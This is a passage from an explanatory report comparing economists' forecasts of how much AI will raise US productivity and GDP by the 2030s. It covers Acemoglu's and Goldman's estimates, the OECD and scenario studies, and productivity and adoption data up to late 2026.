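The historical evidence supports Briggs's view that new work will eventually appear, but gives little indication of how much will appear by 2034. Autor's figures cover eight decades and count jobs, while Goldman needs an estimate of extra output. Acemoglu's calculation implies that new work will add nothing, which is equally hard to defend. *Contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, makes this objection, faulting Acemoglu's paper for claiming to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while leaving out the most important ones. The objection is strongest for forecasts that reach beyond ten years, which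 Acemoglu did not attempt.

However, new work is not the main source of the disagreement. Without the 2.4 points from reallocation and new tasks, Goldman's eventual TFP gain would still be 6.8%, about 13 times Acemoglu's estimate.

### Has Acemoglu changed his estimate?

Acemoglu has become slightly more optimistic but has not given a new estimate. In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported that Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% to 1.5%.

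The following month, Cowen asked Acemoglu on Conversations with Tyler whether he wanted to revise his forecast, given the rapid progress of AI models and the growth of the companies selling them. Acemoglu said he would revise it "up a little bit, but not radically". The models had advanced faster than he expected in 2024, but the applications that firms need had developed more slowly. His case for a low estimate now depends more on the difficulty of putting the technology to use than on its limits.

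Acemoglu also described what could prove him wrong. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might help developers produce applications that small and medium-sized firms could use without adapting them. He said it "would be a game-changer" if many such products appeared within two or three years, but he still expected the process to be fairly slow.

Cowen suggested that AI might add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as the information technology boom did in the late 1990s. That would be about 5% over ten years. Acemoglu disagreed, pointing out that the boom followed some 20 years of investment and that productivity growth over the whole period was not especially fast. He expects one or two years of very rapid growth between 2024 and 2034 but only a modest gain over the decade, so a single strong year would fit his forecast as well as Goldman's.

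In his July essay, Acemoglu expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years, according to 虎嗅网. This is close to the 4.6% in his 2024 paper, but that figure covers all the tasks AI affects, including those in which it makes people more productive without replacing them. The new figure is therefore compatible with AI assisting in a larger share of work.

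In October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the posts, which begin with AI safety and democratic control rather than productivity. Acemoglu calls the models' abilities impressive but suspects that the models are brittle and will malfunction more often as people demand more of them. If so, firms will have to keep checking AI's work, which would limit the savings. Acemoglu also wants to confine AI to safe domains, but Gans objects that this would hold back experimentation and make it harder for new companies to find uses for it.

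If Acemoglu doubled the share of AI-exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, from 23% to 46%, his formula would give a TFP gain of 1.3% over ten years, still well below Goldman's estimate.

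## Where do other forecasts fall, and what do the data to late 2026 show?

Most other forecasts lie between Acemoglu's and Goldman's. Several use Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### Acemoglu's formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, give the highest of these estimates, a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. They assume that 60% of tasks are exposed to AI, that half of those are profitable to automate, and that automation saves 40% in labour costs, then multiply these figures by a labour share of 57%.

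The 60% figure accounts for the largest part of the difference and is the weakest of the four inputs. It comes from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which used the same method as the IMF's exposure note. It therefore measures the share of workers in highly exposed occupations, but the formula requires the share of work that AI could affect. Replacing it with Acemoglu's 19.9% and keeping the other three inputs would give a TFP gain of 2.3%.

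Aghion and Bunel have a better case for the 50%. They point out that Acemoglu's 23% describes computer vision at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, the rate one study found for recent years, the profitable share reaches about 50% after ten years. If costs halve every year, it reaches 80%.

They estimated the saving by averaging the results of the three studies that Briggs also used. Their estimate of 40% is higher than his 36%, probably because they used the 25% gain that customer-service agents reached after a few months with AI, rather than the initial 14%.

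Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could raise TFP growth by between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, across all the inputs they consider plausible. They also made a separate estimate based on earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. Goldman relied on similar episodes, so its estimate and this historical one share much of their evidence.

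Arnon (2025) used the formula in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He expects AI to make US productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. He puts exposure at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, but starts from the same 23% profitable share and assumes that AI spreads about as slowly as earlier workplace technologies. The boost to annual growth therefore peaks at only 0.2 percentage points, in 2032.

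Arnon's 40% comes from the same research by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu used. They gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, and left all of these tasks out because he counted only those above one half. If Arnon is right, correcting Acemoglu's exposure figure to 40% would double his TFP gain to about 1.3%, which is still far below Goldman's.

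The IMF's 2025 study of Europe, by Misch and colleagues, also adapts the formula. Cunningham's (2025) compilation *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* quotes its main result as a productivity gain of about 1% over five years. Misch and colleagues expect larger gains in richer countries, where more people do office work that AI can help with. They estimate that regulation could reduce Europe's gains by over 30%, assuming it halves exposure to AI in the work it covers. They stopped at five years because the formula does not capture AI's longer-term effects.

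### The OECD: how fast and how widely AI spreads

The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) adds up AI's effects industry by industry. It estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, which compounds to between 2.5% and 6%. The result depends mainly on how quickly firms adopt AI and how many industries benefit.

The number of industries matters because gains in one can shift spending to others. Suppose AI makes legal advice much cheaper but does nothing for nursing. Once people have all the legal advice they want, they spend more of their income on nursing and similar services. Legal services become a smaller share of the economy, so further gains there add less to overall productivity. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

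The OECD has since raised the upper end of its estimates. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put the boost to labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries such as the US and the UK. The 2024 estimate for the US was 0.4 to 0.9 points. Several other G7 countries would gain up to 50% less. In May 2026, Filippucci, Gal and Schief raised the upper estimate for US TFP growth to 0.9 points in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. They found that the Baumol effect is small if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

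### Scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated three possible outcomes for the US in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the paper in September.

| Scenario | Tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | Gain in TFP | Gain in GDP |
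|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 123% | 13.4% | 32.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast in both the share of tasks and the TFP gain, but it reaches those levels about four years earlier. Korinek and colleagues liken the substantial scenario to Goldman's 1.5 points a year, but it is faster than Goldman's forecast that US GDP will be 6.1% higher by 2034. They also group Arnon's Penn Wharton estimate with the substantial scenario, although its 1.5% by 2035 fits the modest one much better.

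The GDP gains are more than twice the TFP gains in all three scenarios, compared with 1.6 or 1.7 times for Goldman and Acemoglu. Korinek and colleagues assume that investment responds strongly to AI, because companies can build data centres within a year or two and raise money worldwide. If investment responded less, the same TFP gains would lead to a smaller gain in GDP.

Even the extreme scenario leaves people doing most of the work, whereas models of near-total automation produce growth of 18% to 30% a year. In most forecasts, extra machines add less and less to output because the number of people available to work with them grows slowly. If machines can do nearly everything, including building more machines, the economy can reinvest its output in machines that do the work of people, and each round of growth speeds up the next. According to Cunningham, the 18% comes from a model by Korinek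 and Suh in which full automation takes 20 years, and the 30% from a model by the research group Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch paper, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

### The forecasts side by side

Cunningham lists most of these forecasts in one column headed "Annual Excess Growth", which mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP. The 18% in that column, for example, is the economy's total growth rate, not just the growth that AI adds. The table below separates the measures.

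| Forecast | Quantity | Place | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Level gain in TFP | US | 2024–2034 | 0.53–0.66% |
| Arnon | Level gain in TFP and GDP | US | By 2035 | 1.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | Level gain in TFP | Developed countries | Ten years | 6.8% |
| Goldman | Level gain in TFP | US | After full adoption | 9.2% |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | Level gain in TFP | US | By 2030 | 0.7%, 3.1%, 13.4% |
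| IMF study of Europe | Level gain in productivity | Europe | Five years | About 1% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | Boost to TFP growth | US | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | Boost to TFP growth | US | Ten years | Up to 0.9 points a year |
| McKinsey | Boost to productivity growth | World | 2023–2040 | 0.1–0.6 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | Boost to labour productivity growth | Developed countries | Ten years | 0.8–1.3 points a year |
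| Goldman | Boost to labour productivity growth | US | Ten years, once about half of firms use AI | 1.5 points a year |
| Acemoglu | Level gain in GDP | US | 2024–2034 | 0.9% |
| Goldman | Level gain in GDP, gross | US | By 2034 | 6.1% |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | Level gain in GDP | US | By 2030 | 1.6%, 8.3%, 32.4% |

The table leaves out a figure that people sometimes cite in support of Goldman. In 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade, in order to study the effects on output and inflation. They took this assumption partly from Goldman's report, so it does not confirm Goldman's estimate. Under this assumption, they found that GDP would be almost 30% higher after ten years.

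### What the productivity data show

US productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But a single quarter is a poor guide, and productivity rose 2.1% over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The two figures imply that it grew at an annual rate of about 1.6% in the previous three quarters. Goldman forecasts growth of 1.7% a year to 2029.

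Productivity has nevertheless been growing faster than before the pandemic, and economists disagree about whether AI is a cause. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies digital technology, saw the AI take-off in the latest jobs data. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which would mean productivity was higher than it had seemed if output was unchanged. The economist Torsten Slok found no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation. In March, after a large upward revision to the productivity data, aleximas sided with Brynjolfsson in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review on Substack.

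Such revisions show that productivity rose but not why. A better test of AI's effect is whether productivity rose most where people use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that productivity tended to grow faster in industries that used AI more. However, a small group of industries produced most of the national improvement, and AI use explained little of that improvement.

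Federal Reserve Board economists reached a similar conclusion in a staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which does not necessarily represent the Board's views. They judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, but think large and lasting effects are likely to come. They attribute the recent improvement in productivity mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread. They completed most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

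In March 2026, Goldman's economists also found no economy-wide link between AI and productivity, though they reported median gains of around 30% in a few specific uses. Both findings can hold because people use AI for a small share of their work, about 1.4% of all work tasks in mid-2026 according to Korinek and colleagues' estimate. A 30% gain on 1.4% of tasks raises output by about 0.4% spread over several years, which is less than normal fluctuations in productivity.

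The 30% is also close to the savings that Acemoglu (27%) and Briggs (36%) assumed. That part of both forecasts has held up so far.

Small effects by 2026 are consistent with Goldman's forecast, which has AI adding nothing to growth before 2027. Goldman's team said in October 2023 that the impact was unlikely to show up for many years (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Arnon expected AI to add just 0.01 points in 2025. The three scenarios for 2030 start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. The data are harder to reconcile with Aghion and Bunel's comparison with electricity, which implies that AI would add 1.3 points a year from 2024.

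### Investment is not productivity

AI has already raised GDP in another way, through investment and rising share prices. Building a data centre counts towards GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses the computers inside. Rising share prices add to demand because shareholders feel richer and spend more. Hatzius said in October 2026 that the lift from these two sources was near its peak.

The forecasts in the table are about how much more people will produce per hour when they use AI, after the investment has been made. Neither strong GDP growth during an investment boom nor the end of the boom is therefore enough to tell whether Goldman is right.

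### How widely do firms use AI?

Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues found that 18% of US firms were using AI in late 2025. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms were more likely to use AI. Arnon's data show that earlier technologies took about a decade to reach 40% to 50% of workers. At that pace, AI adoption may not reach one half, the level at which Goldman's boost begins, until the early 2030s.

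A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The productivity gains that executives perceived from AI were larger than the measured gains.

The gains also seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from lower costs. Acemoglu's formula counts only cost savings, so it could miss some of these gains. But some of the extra demand may have shifted from competitors, which would add nothing to the economy as a whole.

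### Which assumptions about capability are out of date?

AI models have improved much faster than productivity. METR, which tests AI models, measures the longest task a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. It has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for the best public models now.

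In 2023, Goldman set a ceiling on the difficulty of tasks it assumed AI could do, which excluded work such as studying international tax law. That ceiling now looks too low, but METR's tasks do not correspond to the levels on Goldman's scale, so they cannot be used to set a new one. Raising the ceiling to level 6 would nearly double Goldman's estimate of AI's boost to growth, to 2.9 points a year, but the bank still uses 1.5.

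In 2024, Acemoglu also expected slower progress than AI models have since made. The assumptions about AI's cost may be out of date too. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If the cost of AI falls by a similar factor, it is falling much faster than the 22% a year that Aghion and Bunel assumed, and more tasks would be worth automating than even they expected.

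In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek said that however impressive AI becomes, it does nothing for the economy until people use it. In his own model, if AI could already help with all cognitive work, which he and his colleagues put at 62% of all work, but people used it for only a tenth of that work, a 35% productivity gain on each task would raise TFP by just 1.1%. A tenth is their estimate of how much people used AI in mid-2026 for the tasks then within its reach.

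Tasks that are long on METR's scale also aren't necessarily profitable to automate. A model that completes a three-day task half the time may save a firm a lot of money if a quick test shows whether the result is right, but most of the saving is lost if an expert has to spend two days checking it. METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and much office work doesn't have them.

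Firms may also have to reorganise before AI raises their productivity. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. Productivity rose only from the 1910s, about thirty years after electric power was introduced, when smaller motors let each machine run on its own and owners could rearrange the factory floor.
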